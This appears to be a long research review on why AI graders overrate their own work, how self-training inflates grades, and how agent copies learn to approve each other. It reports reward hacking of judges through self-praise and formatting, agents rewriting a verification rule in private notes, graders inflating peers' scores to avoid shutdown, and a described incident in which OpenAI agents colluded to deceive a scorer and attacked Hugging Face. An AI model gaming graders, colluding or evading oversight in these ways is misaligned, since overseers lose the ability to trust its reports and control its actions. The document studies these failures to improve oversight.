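*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 NeurIPS abstract, describes a similar effect for actions the model did not choose. After experimenters forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20 per cent less risky than when they judged it in isolation. The models had not decided to click, so they had no reasoning of their own to defend.

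### What triggers the bias

Telling a model that it wrote a patch has little effect on how it rates the patch. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in the baseline format and changed only the stated author, which was the model itself, another model, or nobody. Each model's average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Models were much more lenient when the patch appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output.

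In the coding tests, the strong bias appeared only when a patch was presented as the grader's own earlier output and the grader had really written it. When the experimenters inserted another model's patch in the same position, the bias often vanished. The grader must therefore be responding to something in the text, plausibly familiar wording, though the experiment does not identify what.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before it rated the security of its own code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either. The bias is therefore unlikely to come from rating the code too quickly.

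The effect has been compared to commitment bias in people, who may continue with a failing plan because they chose it. A multiple-choice test gives this comparison some support. Models rated every option, chose one, and then rated all the options again. They tended to rate the chosen option higher the second time. The questions included 1,000 with no correct answer, where knowledge of the subject could not justify the increase. The effect was weaker and less consistent than in the coding tests.

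*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related pattern, in which models corrected external errors but failed to correct identical errors in their own output. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may distort their evaluations. Coherence cannot be the whole explanation, since a model that was only staying consistent with the conversation should grade another model's patch just as kindly when it is inserted there.

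Khullar and colleagues doubt that scheming, in which a model deliberately deceives its overseers, explains their results, because the models they tested are very unlikely to be scheming. The weak effect of stated authorship also suggests that scheming is not the cause, since a grader that deliberately protected its copies should respond when told that a copy wrote the patch.

This conclusion implies that a model's self-grades may be unsafe to rely on even when there is evidence that it is not scheming. It also means that when a grader passes its own bad work, this is not strong evidence of scheming.

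### Why fixed examples overrate a self-grader

Developers usually test a grader on a fixed set of labelled examples, because the set is easy to reuse and lets everyone compare results. People or other models usually wrote those examples, so the set leaves out the grader's own work, which is what it will grade in use.

Khullar and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the two formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. When GPT-5 rated the same kind of patches in those formats, its AUROC was 0.92 and 0.89. Some of the gap could reflect differences in the two graders' abilities, but GPT-5 also reached 0.99 in the baseline format, which shows that it could separate the patches.

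A developer who relied on the fixed examples would therefore choose the wrong pass mark. Suppose broken patches in those examples average 3 out of 10 and almost none score above 6, so the developer passes anything rated 7 or higher. If the grader, once deployed, scores its own broken patches three points higher, those that would have scored 4, 5 or 6 will pass, and the developer could not have predicted this from the fixed examples.

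Fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias. In one set of computer-use scenarios, ratings became more lenient even though none of the models had produced the actions. But in a test with fixed essays, the average shift favoured the grader in only three of ten models. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded essays presented as its own 0.74 points more leniently, while Gemma 3 27B graded them 2.42 points more harshly. A developer who ran only this test might conclude that most models grade their own work too harshly.

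Grading the work in a fresh context removes most of the self-attribution effect. This costs more than asking a follow-up question, which can reuse the computation already done on the conversation, so developers have a financial reason to choose the riskier follow-up. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and it is unclear how large the bias becomes over a long working session.

### What developers measure

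Anthropic tests its models for self-preference because it uses them to review one another's behaviour. It publishes the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany its new models, and an early version of the test appears in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. The model either chose the best AI system from a set of benchmark scores or chose its favourite of several poems that the prompt attributed to different AI models. In the control condition, code names replaced the model names. Opus 4.5 favoured itself less than other recent Claude models favoured themselves, and on the benchmark version it was often biased against itself.

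The later test is closer to ordinary grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a grader scoring transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which contained unacceptable acts such as misleading the user or expanding the agent's own permissions. Each prompt attributed the transcript to either Claude or another company's leading model. Anthropic had actually used a smaller Claude model, different from all the graders, to write every transcript, so that the graders' ability to recognise their own work would not affect the result.

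The favouritism was small in the larger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded transcripts measurably more kindly when they were labelled as Claude's, especially when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude. The difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It was less than 0.1 points for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, too small for Anthropic to distinguish from zero.

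Progress since then has been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported no significant bias but noted that Claude Opus 4.7 had shown one. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported the first clear bias since Opus 4.7, at 0.1 points out of 10. This is about equal to the upper limit for Mythos Preview, so the change from "not significant" to "clear" may partly reflect more precise measurement.

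These figures do not contradict the much larger effects that Khullar and colleagues found, because the tests change different things.

| Test | What the grader judges | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference with checkable answers | Two answers, one of them its own | Which of the two is correct | The question |
| Self-attribution, Khullar and colleagues | One patch or action | Whether it appears as the model's own output or in the user's message | The text of the patch or action |
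| Stated author, Anthropic | One transcript that a different Claude model wrote | The author named in the prompt | The transcript |

Anthropic's later test varies the stated author, which Khullar and colleagues also found to have little effect. In their coding tests, the strong bias arose when the grader had written the text and the text also appeared as its own earlier output. Anthropic's test leaves out both conditions, so a model could score close to zero on it and still overrate its own broken patches when someone asks about them in a follow-up question.

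The self-preference test checks only whether a grader becomes lenient when it is told that it is judging a Claude model. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored how well Mythos Preview followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and Anthropic cites the test as a reason to think that bias did not greatly affect those scores. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model may receive favourable scores simply because it reasons in the same way as its grader.

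*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of how Anthropic assessed a later model, makes a similar objection. Most of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Changing the author's name in the prompt cannot settle the objection about shared assumptions, because the grader has the same assumptions whichever name it sees.

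## Wrong answers that convince the model that wrote them

A grader with no reference answer has to judge work by whether it looks right, so it can pass wrong work that looks right, even if it doesn't favour its own network and its weights haven't changed. Training can then teach the actor to produce more of this work.

Suppose the coding agent writes eight patches for a bug, and three work. The grader passes those three, rejects four with obvious faults, and passes one broken patch because its fault is hard to see. The update makes all four passed patches more likely, including the broken one, and makes the rejected ones less likely. After many such updates, the agent's broken patches mostly have faults that the grader misses. In the toy formula $J = a + (1-a)f$, the false-pass rate $f$ has risen, although the grader would still give any patch the same grade as before.

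### A test with a hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran this kind of loop on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, with Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In each round the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them itself, without seeing the solution. Zhou then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers to the same question that it had rejected. As an outside check, Zhou used an answer key that never appeared in a prompt or affected a reward.

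For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of test answers that the grader passed rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, while the share that were actually correct fell slightly, from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the actor reply in a rigid format with its reasoning mode off. The actor therefore failed many problems that the same model can solve when it works them out. This produced plenty of errors to study but makes the setting less like ordinary use.

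Because one network did both jobs, the grader might only have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the starting model grade wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-pass rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion one, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. When Zhou instead rewarded matches with the answer key, the same procedure raised accuracy by 0.03 and left the inflation almost unchanged, which suggests that the self-grade was the cause.

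The effect doesn't appear every time. With Gemma-3-12B as both actor and grader, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern with GRPO and frozen judges. Across 12 pairings of small Qwen2.5 actors with various judges, acceptance rose wherever Wang recorded it, but no pairing gained more than 0.04 in accuracy on new problems. In the pairing closest to self-grading, where the actor and judge were the same size and from the same model family, acceptance rose from 0.78 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.43. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's acceptance raised the larger actor's accuracy by 0.054, but the smaller actor still made no detectable gain.

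### How far grades can drift from the truth

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass, and $m$ the share of right answers that the grader rejects. The pass rate is $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$. Subtracting the true accuracy $a$ gives the grade inflation:

$$(1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a.$$

If 20 of every 100 answers are right, a grader that passes everything overstates accuracy by 80 percentage points, the maximum possible. Zhou measured an overstatement of 74 points after training, up from about 51 before, so training raised it from a little under two thirds of the maximum to more than nine tenths.

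The inequality follows from arithmetic, so no experiment could violate it, but experiments can usefully show how close the gap comes to the ceiling in different settings. When the 4-billion-parameter model could reason at length, its accuracy was 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09, against a ceiling of 0.16. The small gap is partly misleading, because the model gave fewer wrong answers but the grader still passed 54 per cent of them.

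### What makes a wrong answer convincing

In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers that passed after training were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, but they contained arithmetic mistakes. In a typical case from Wang, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The answer has the correct number for each child but gives their sum as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted it.

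This kind of persuasion seems to need written-out reasoning. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained student models to answer factual questions in a few words. On training questions, each judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the students had memorised particular wrong answers that their judge accepted. But when a grader rewarded length, models gave longer answers to new questions too.

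An actor can also raise its score by praising its work. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba trained models to predict how software responds to an agent's actions. The models learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to their predictions, which raised the judge's scores without improving accuracy. The team based part of the reward on executable checks that praise couldn't influence, and told the judge to require exact matches wherever the correct output was fixed.

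Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how much such claims can raise a model's score. One of their methods trained a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written to maximise a rubric score, then applied reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as judge. By step 600, 75.2 per cent of the model's answers to science questions contained language such as claims to be correct or to meet the rubric. When asked for a derivation, the model in one case described it as complete without supplying it and received full marks, while another model's response that gave formulas scored 0.648. When the same judge regraded the answers flagged for this language, with an instruction not to credit such claims, the method's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

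The judge could therefore discount the praise once someone had noticed the problem. Anyone who reads the answers can recognise self-praise in plain English, so it isn't a passing signal in the sense used here.

Formatting can have a similar effect even when the judge has the reference answer. *When the Judge Gets Played*, a 2026 blog post by Jinyan Su, describes a model that learned to fill its answers with headings, bullet points and sections of "key context". On a test the model had not trained on, GPT-4o compared its answers with the reference and marked 31.3 per cent correct, but only 6.7 per cent contained the reference answer. When Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers without changing their content, their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. The habit appeared in only one of 16 training runs and did not recur after Su switched to a much shorter grading prompt. Zhou's answer key avoided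 this weakness because a program matched the answers.

### Errors that unrelated judges accept

If an actor has learned the quirks of its own grader, a different grader should catch the errors. Zhou tested this by having other models grade the 4-billion-parameter actor's wrong answers. These figures come from the most conservative of three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed after training |
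|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the actor's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have passed $0.91 \times 0.57 \times 0.92 = 47\%$ of the wrong answers. The real panel passed 55%, only 2 percentage points less than Llama, the strictest judge, passed alone.

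Zhou's explanation is that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers are plausible, and each judge passes 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, which is 50 per cent overall. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would pass the same wrong answer 12.5 per cent of the time. Here they do so about 36 per cent of the time, nearly always on the plausible ones. Other voting rules have the same weakness, because an answer plausible enough to convince every judge passes under any of them.

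Making the panel's verdict the reward raised the panel's false-pass rate from 41 to 73 per cent. It also raised the false-pass rate of Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, from 56 to 85 per cent.

These results weaken the case that a rising pass rate comes from collusion through a private code, because plausible wrong answers are enough to raise it. Llama and Gemma took no part in the original training, so the actor could not have established a code with them, yet both accepted more of its wrong answers.

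The experiment doesn't rule out that the actor also learned a code. Rejections of wrong answers fell by almost three quarters when the grader was Qwen, the actor's own model, by about two thirds when it was Gemma, and by only about a sixth when it was Llama. Some of what the actor learned may therefore work better on Qwen than on other models, although Llama may just be harder to persuade. Evidence for a code would have to come from the part of the effect that doesn't transfer to other models.

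Models also share many errors without any such training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that more accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors, and proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to fail together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the overlap extends to decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader. Its data could not separate several possible causes, including shared training and overly literal reading of the rubric.

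Two models that agree may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that some false agreements show up as contradictions. In the others, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so their verdicts look consistent.

Shared errors can also make judges reject good work. Yue and Vance made their judges stricter to teach models to say "I don't know" when unsure. A majority vote of five judges then rejected at least ten of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The two models trained on those verdicts refused to name 85 and 95 per cent of the former-state capitals they had previously known.

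### Why a fresh context is not enough

Grade inflation can build up within a conversation without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit college application essays over five rounds, using feedback and scores from another instance of the same model. Human graders scored the essays against the same rubric. The model's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. When another copy of the grader was shown each essay on its own, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

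The gap was clear when author and grader saw the same number of earlier rounds. When they saw different numbers, it was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 starting essays, a modest gap could have gone undetected. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The effect was weaker in GPT-4.

Separating the contexts would not have prevented Zhou's result, because the grader already saw only the question and the answer. A fresh context removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but an answer that training has made persuasive is still persuasive to a grader seeing it for the first time.

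### Committing to an answer first

Zhou found a remedy that uses the same model. Telling the grader to recompute the solution before grading left the false-pass rate at 0.719. When the grader instead had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the actor's, the rate fell to 0.012. The grader could see the actor's answer in both cases. Hiding it until the grader had finished gave about the same result.

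The likely reason is that a grader asked to check a solution tends to follow it, and so repeats its mistakes. If the grader reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it passes a wrong answer only when it happens to make the identical mistake. With $s$ as the share of these problems that the grader can solve,

$$f \le 1 - s.$$

Zhou's grader solved 93 per cent of the problems, which puts the ceiling at 0.07. A rate of 0.719 is about ten times that, so the "recomputed" solutions must have depended heavily on the answers they were meant to check.

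The method also worked as a reward in training. When the grader solved each problem without seeing the actor's answer, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented inflation, but the actor's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

Having the grader commit to its own solution first fails when the grader can't solve the task. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, had a grader select the one it rated highest, and compared the pass rate of the selected programs with hidden tests. When the same small model was the grader, committing first raised the inflation from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of its own solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter grader, the inflation fell from 0.378 to 0.227. Essays and research reports pose a different problem because they have no single final answer to compare.

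The maths experiment also favoured the remedy, because the actor worked with its reasoning switched off, while the same network as grader could solve nearly everything the actor got wrong. In ordinary self-grading, both roles have the same ability, and the grader is most likely to fail on the problems that the actor fails. In the formula, $s$ refers to those problems, so it could be far below 0.93. Zhou acknowledges that the protection weakens if the two roles' errors are strongly correlated.

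### When self-training collapses and when it holds up

Instead of grading each answer, some training methods have the model answer a question several times and reward every answer that matches the majority. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15, training reinforces 12 whether or not it is right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that under idealised conditions this drives a model towards always giving its initial majority answer. This helps if that answer is usually right, but otherwise it reinforces the model's mistakes.

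In the main experiment, training on answers chosen by vote at first worked as well as training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Careful tuning only postponed this collapse to around step 1,000. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had already reported a similar collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model learned to answer 0 to unrelated science problems. On one problem, its working reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams of sugar, but it still gave 0 as the final answer. Every attempt agreed, so every attempt earned the full reward. The 0 resembles a convention, since it is an arbitrary answer that earns the reward only because every attempt gives it, but anyone reading the answers would notice it.

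Self-training works better when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested a model that graded its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The grades became less accurate around step 200 as the actor exploited the grader, but they then recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout. In *RLSR* (2025), a Qwen 2.5 model trained on its own grades kept improving at integration, even though it passed about 10 per cent of wrong answers and failed about 10 per cent of correct ones. Its false-pass rate rose slowly during training, so a longer run might have had worse results. In chess, where the value of a move depends on what the opponent does, *S3Gym* (2026) found that models' judgements of their own moves were close to random.

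Whether the model collapses also depends on the amount of training data. He and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on 128 problems or fewer, but consistent collapse with 512 or more, probably because the smaller sets changed the model less.

Updating the grader can help if it learns from the actor's recent work. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), a search agent exploited a grader that received no further training. Retraining the grader on data the system generated reduced the exploitation, and adding real data improved the agent's accuracy further.

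Yue and Vance instead held the vote before training began. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. The actor could not raise its reward by making its later attempts agree, because the key did not depend on them. In five of six combinations of model and dataset, this method scored within 0.7 points (out of 100) of training on the real answer key, or higher. In the sixth, the model was so overconfident that its answers were right only half the time even when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Raising the threshold to 27 closed the gap, but choosing a threshold requires some questions with known answers.

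## Copies of a model that learn to approve each other

In most of the experiments so far, the grader had no memory of earlier gradings. Agents that review each other's work over a long project do remember earlier reviews, and two copies of a model can learn from them to approve each other's work without checking it. This can happen without any change to their weights, because the copies learn from the text they carry forward.

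### A rule the agents cannot satisfy

Shi, Zhang and Yang built a game to study this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents running on the same model play ten episodes. In each episode, both agents do their own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and then exchange short messages. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work, finds out whether that verdict was correct, and writes a private note that stays in its memory.

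An agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete log, the record of every tool call made during the task. A log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the five rounds of messages carry only about 1,000 characters in total. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the rule requires both agents to reject. An episode counts as collusive if both accept anyway.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE* that, across the ten models in the original study, agents started accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6 per cent of games, though never in the first episode. On the ten task sequences they compared, the share of episodes affected ranged from 14 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of its tasks than any other model but still colluded in 82 per cent of episodes, so being good at the tasks does not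 prevent collusion.

This measure of collusion includes correct work, and most of the work the agents accepted was correct. But accepted work was no more likely to be correct than the work as a whole. When Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, 13 per cent of all the work was wrong, and their figures imply that about 14 per cent of the accepted work was wrong.

### Why the feedback favours acceptance

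An agent earns 10 points when it accepts correct work or rejects wrong work. It earns another 10 when its partner judges its work correctly, but its own verdict doesn't affect that. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner's work is correct. An agent without the log earns $10p$ on average by accepting and $10(1-p)$ by rejecting, so accepting earns more whenever $p$ is above one half.

Qwen3.6-27B got 87 per cent of its tasks right, so accepting blindly was worth 8.7 points per episode and obeying the rule was worth 1.3. Over ten episodes, an obedient agent would be told about nine times that its verdict was wrong. The prompt asked agents to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the rule took priority. Yet every untrained agent in Luo and colleagues' run had accepted without the log by the sixth episode.

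In the original study's published records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a private note loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Among agents that were still rejecting, 63.8 per cent accepted in the episode after such a note, compared with 11.4 per cent after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2 per cent and zero. The notes may not have caused the change, since an agent already inclined to accept might write one to justify itself.

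Penalising agents for accepting wrong work seems an obvious fix. Suppose accepting earns $+1$ if the work is right and $-(1+\lambda)$ if it is wrong, while rejecting earns $-1$ and $+1$ respectively. Without the log, the expected rewards are

$$\text{accept: } p-(1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } 1-2p,$$

and accepting still pays better whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty must exceed about 11.4 at $p = 0.87$, 36 at 0.95, and 196 at 0.99. A penalty of 12 would deter blind acceptance from these agents, but only until they were right more than 87.5 per cent of the time. If the developer raises the penalty far enough to be safe, a few rare, enormous penalties dominate the training signal.

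The incentive is reasonable in one sense, since accepting everything from a partner who is right 99 per cent of the time leads to few mistakes. But a reviewer that does this misses all the errors the review is meant to catch.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

PROVE, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, makes the reward depend on whether the log arrived.

| What the agent has | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting |
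|---|---|---|
| Complete log, and the work is right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, and the work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting scores one point more than accepting for any value of $p$, so the reward needs no adjustment as agents improve. An agent that rejects everything gets less reward than one that obtains the log and judges correctly, so both agents have a reason to send logs when they can. A simple program compares the text to check whether the log arrived.

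Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each. The agents still saw the original misleading feedback during play, and only the reward used to update the weights changed. On ten new task sequences run for the full ten episodes, collusion fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent of episodes. The trained agents solved 86.5 per cent of their tasks, compared with 87.0 per cent before training. The confidence interval for that change runs from a loss of 5.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.0, so a modest loss is possible.

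Trained agents still sometimes concluded that the rule should be loosened, but they seldom acted on that conclusion. When told that a rejection was wrong, they wrote a note loosening the rule 32 per cent of the time, down from 78 per cent. After writing such a note, they accepted without the log 9 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent.

Because the same weights do the tasks and the reviewing, training a model to review can make it worse at the tasks. Luo and colleagues tried a version that trained the model only on its messages, verdicts and notes. After four updates it solved 80.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 85.8 per cent for the untrained model. Adding a reward for getting its own task right raised this to 86.7 per cent. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training a model on answers made it worse at grading.

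A trained pair might have stopped colluding only because neither partner encouraged the other. To test this, Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 69.0 per cent for its untrained partner. The trained agent's restraint therefore doesn't depend on its partner also being trained.

PROVE helps less when agents can send the log. With the message limit, the share of verdicts that accepted wrong work fell from 10.5 to 0.5 per cent, largely because trained agents rejected almost everything. Without the limit, the combined figures for the two settings imply that it fell only from about 9 to 7.5 per cent. Agents trained with PROVE seem to learn to follow the rule more than to spot faults.

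It also needs a rule that says what evidence a verdict requires, and a check on that evidence that the agents cannot influence. "Approve the patch only after the tests pass" meets these requirements, but judging an essay does not, and developers use self-grading mostly for tasks like essay judging. Schemes that reward a grader for finding faults do not depend on such a rule.

### Collusion after the reward or the partner changes

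PROVE changes a model before the game starts. A developer who discovers collusion in a running system would more likely stop the reward or replace an agent. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested these responses on a shorter version of the game, in which the agents checked code and had two rounds of messages. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 games at the second episode in which both agents accepted, then resumed the same games under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

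| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice to the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting without the log, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
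| Reward stops, one agent's memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both agents' memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour, but once collusion had formed, most pairs continued without the reward. The unexplained penalty reversed the incentive. With 10 points deducted, accepting earns $10p - 10 = -10(1-p)$ and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, so rejecting earns more unless the partner is never wrong. Two of the three models barely changed their behaviour, which suggests that they were acting on a conclusion they had already drawn and not on the current payoff, although they had only four episodes to notice the change.

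Replacing one agent with a fresh copy of the same model stopped the pair from colluding only because the newcomer followed the rule. With the reward off, the remaining agent still accepted without the log in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its verdicts for the three models in the table's order. With the reward on, collusion often returned. Gemini pairs with one experienced agent colluded within five episodes in 13 of 15 games, compared with 4 of 15 for pairs of fresh agents. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. DeepSeek pairs of both kinds colluded in every game.

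Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 games in which the newcomer was a different model, so this kind of mutual approval doesn't require shared weights. Using different models to act and grade could remove some shared errors, but it would not remove the incentive to approve each other.

The agents seem to have lowered their standard of evidence rather than made a pact to protect each other. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner's log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points for an honest "no". Colluding agents gave no untrue answers in 60 chances. Cahyono also planted faults in one agent's work and removed the message limit, which let the agents see the evidence. The agents then went back to rejecting bad work. Two of the three models accepted none of the 45 faulty pieces, and Gemini accepted two.

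Cahyono acknowledges that accepting a summary was also a sensible response to a rule that nobody could satisfy. It is harder to justify after a notice that the reward has stopped. The study selected pairs that had colluded fairly quickly, so it may overstate how persistent collusion is. Persistence also depends on the task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, the same notice reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes.

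*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by contrast, reports that every model tested acted to protect another model, although nobody had assigned that goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes graders that inflated the scores of weak peers to keep them above a shutdown threshold. The verification game had no such threat, so the models in it had nothing to protect a peer from.

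### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI cooperated against a grader on a much larger scale. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

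METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their staff spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, but the released model GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

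The agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing the task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the answer illegitimately. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

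METR and Redwood said in a statement to Forlini (2026), for *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents put nearly all their effort into convincing the scorer that they had earned the answer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others.

OpenAI's report describes the agents' attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but METR's report concludes that the main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits better because the agents could already produce the answers.

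Training had probably encouraged the cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, but it found rare cases in training where agents had used improvised channels instead and received rewards that reinforced the habit. During one of the research model's training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service. Staff took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

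Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a day after another security alert. None of the alerts in OpenAI's account came from the benchmark's scores.

The incident is strong evidence that many copies of a model will work together to fool a grader when they cannot do the task. The scorer was not the agents' own network and had no part in the plan, so the incident does not show a network colluding with itself as grader. It is also poor evidence for covert codes between copies, because the investigators could read the messages and the agents explicitly discussed trying to deceive the grader in their private reasoning. OpenAI found little sign that the agents were also trying to deceive human reviewers.

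## How private codes arise in self-play and emergent communication

The agents at OpenAI wrote to one another in readable language, so investigators could follow their plans. Learning systems can also develop codes that nobody designed and outsiders cannot read. Most of the evidence comes from cooperative games, in which the players win or lose together and must find a way to share information.

### A code that starts with luck

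The philosopher David Lewis described signalling games in 1969. In the simplest version, the world is in one of two states. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or 2, and both players win if the act matches the state. Two codes work perfectly, since A can stand for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse. Neither is better, so the players can't choose between them by reasoning alone. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes a convention in Lewis's sense as "a self-sustaining regularity" that settles this kind of problem.

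In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) studied players who follow a simple learning rule. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. Each player chooses by drawing a ball from the relevant urn and putting it back. After a win, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn. After a loss, nothing changes.

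Suppose the state is 2, the sender happens to draw A, and the receiver happens to draw 2. They win by luck. The sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B, so the chance of sending A in that state rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The chance that the receiver answers A with act 2 also rises to 2/3. The next time the state is 2, the players win with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 0.61.$$

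A second win through A would raise both choices to 3/4.

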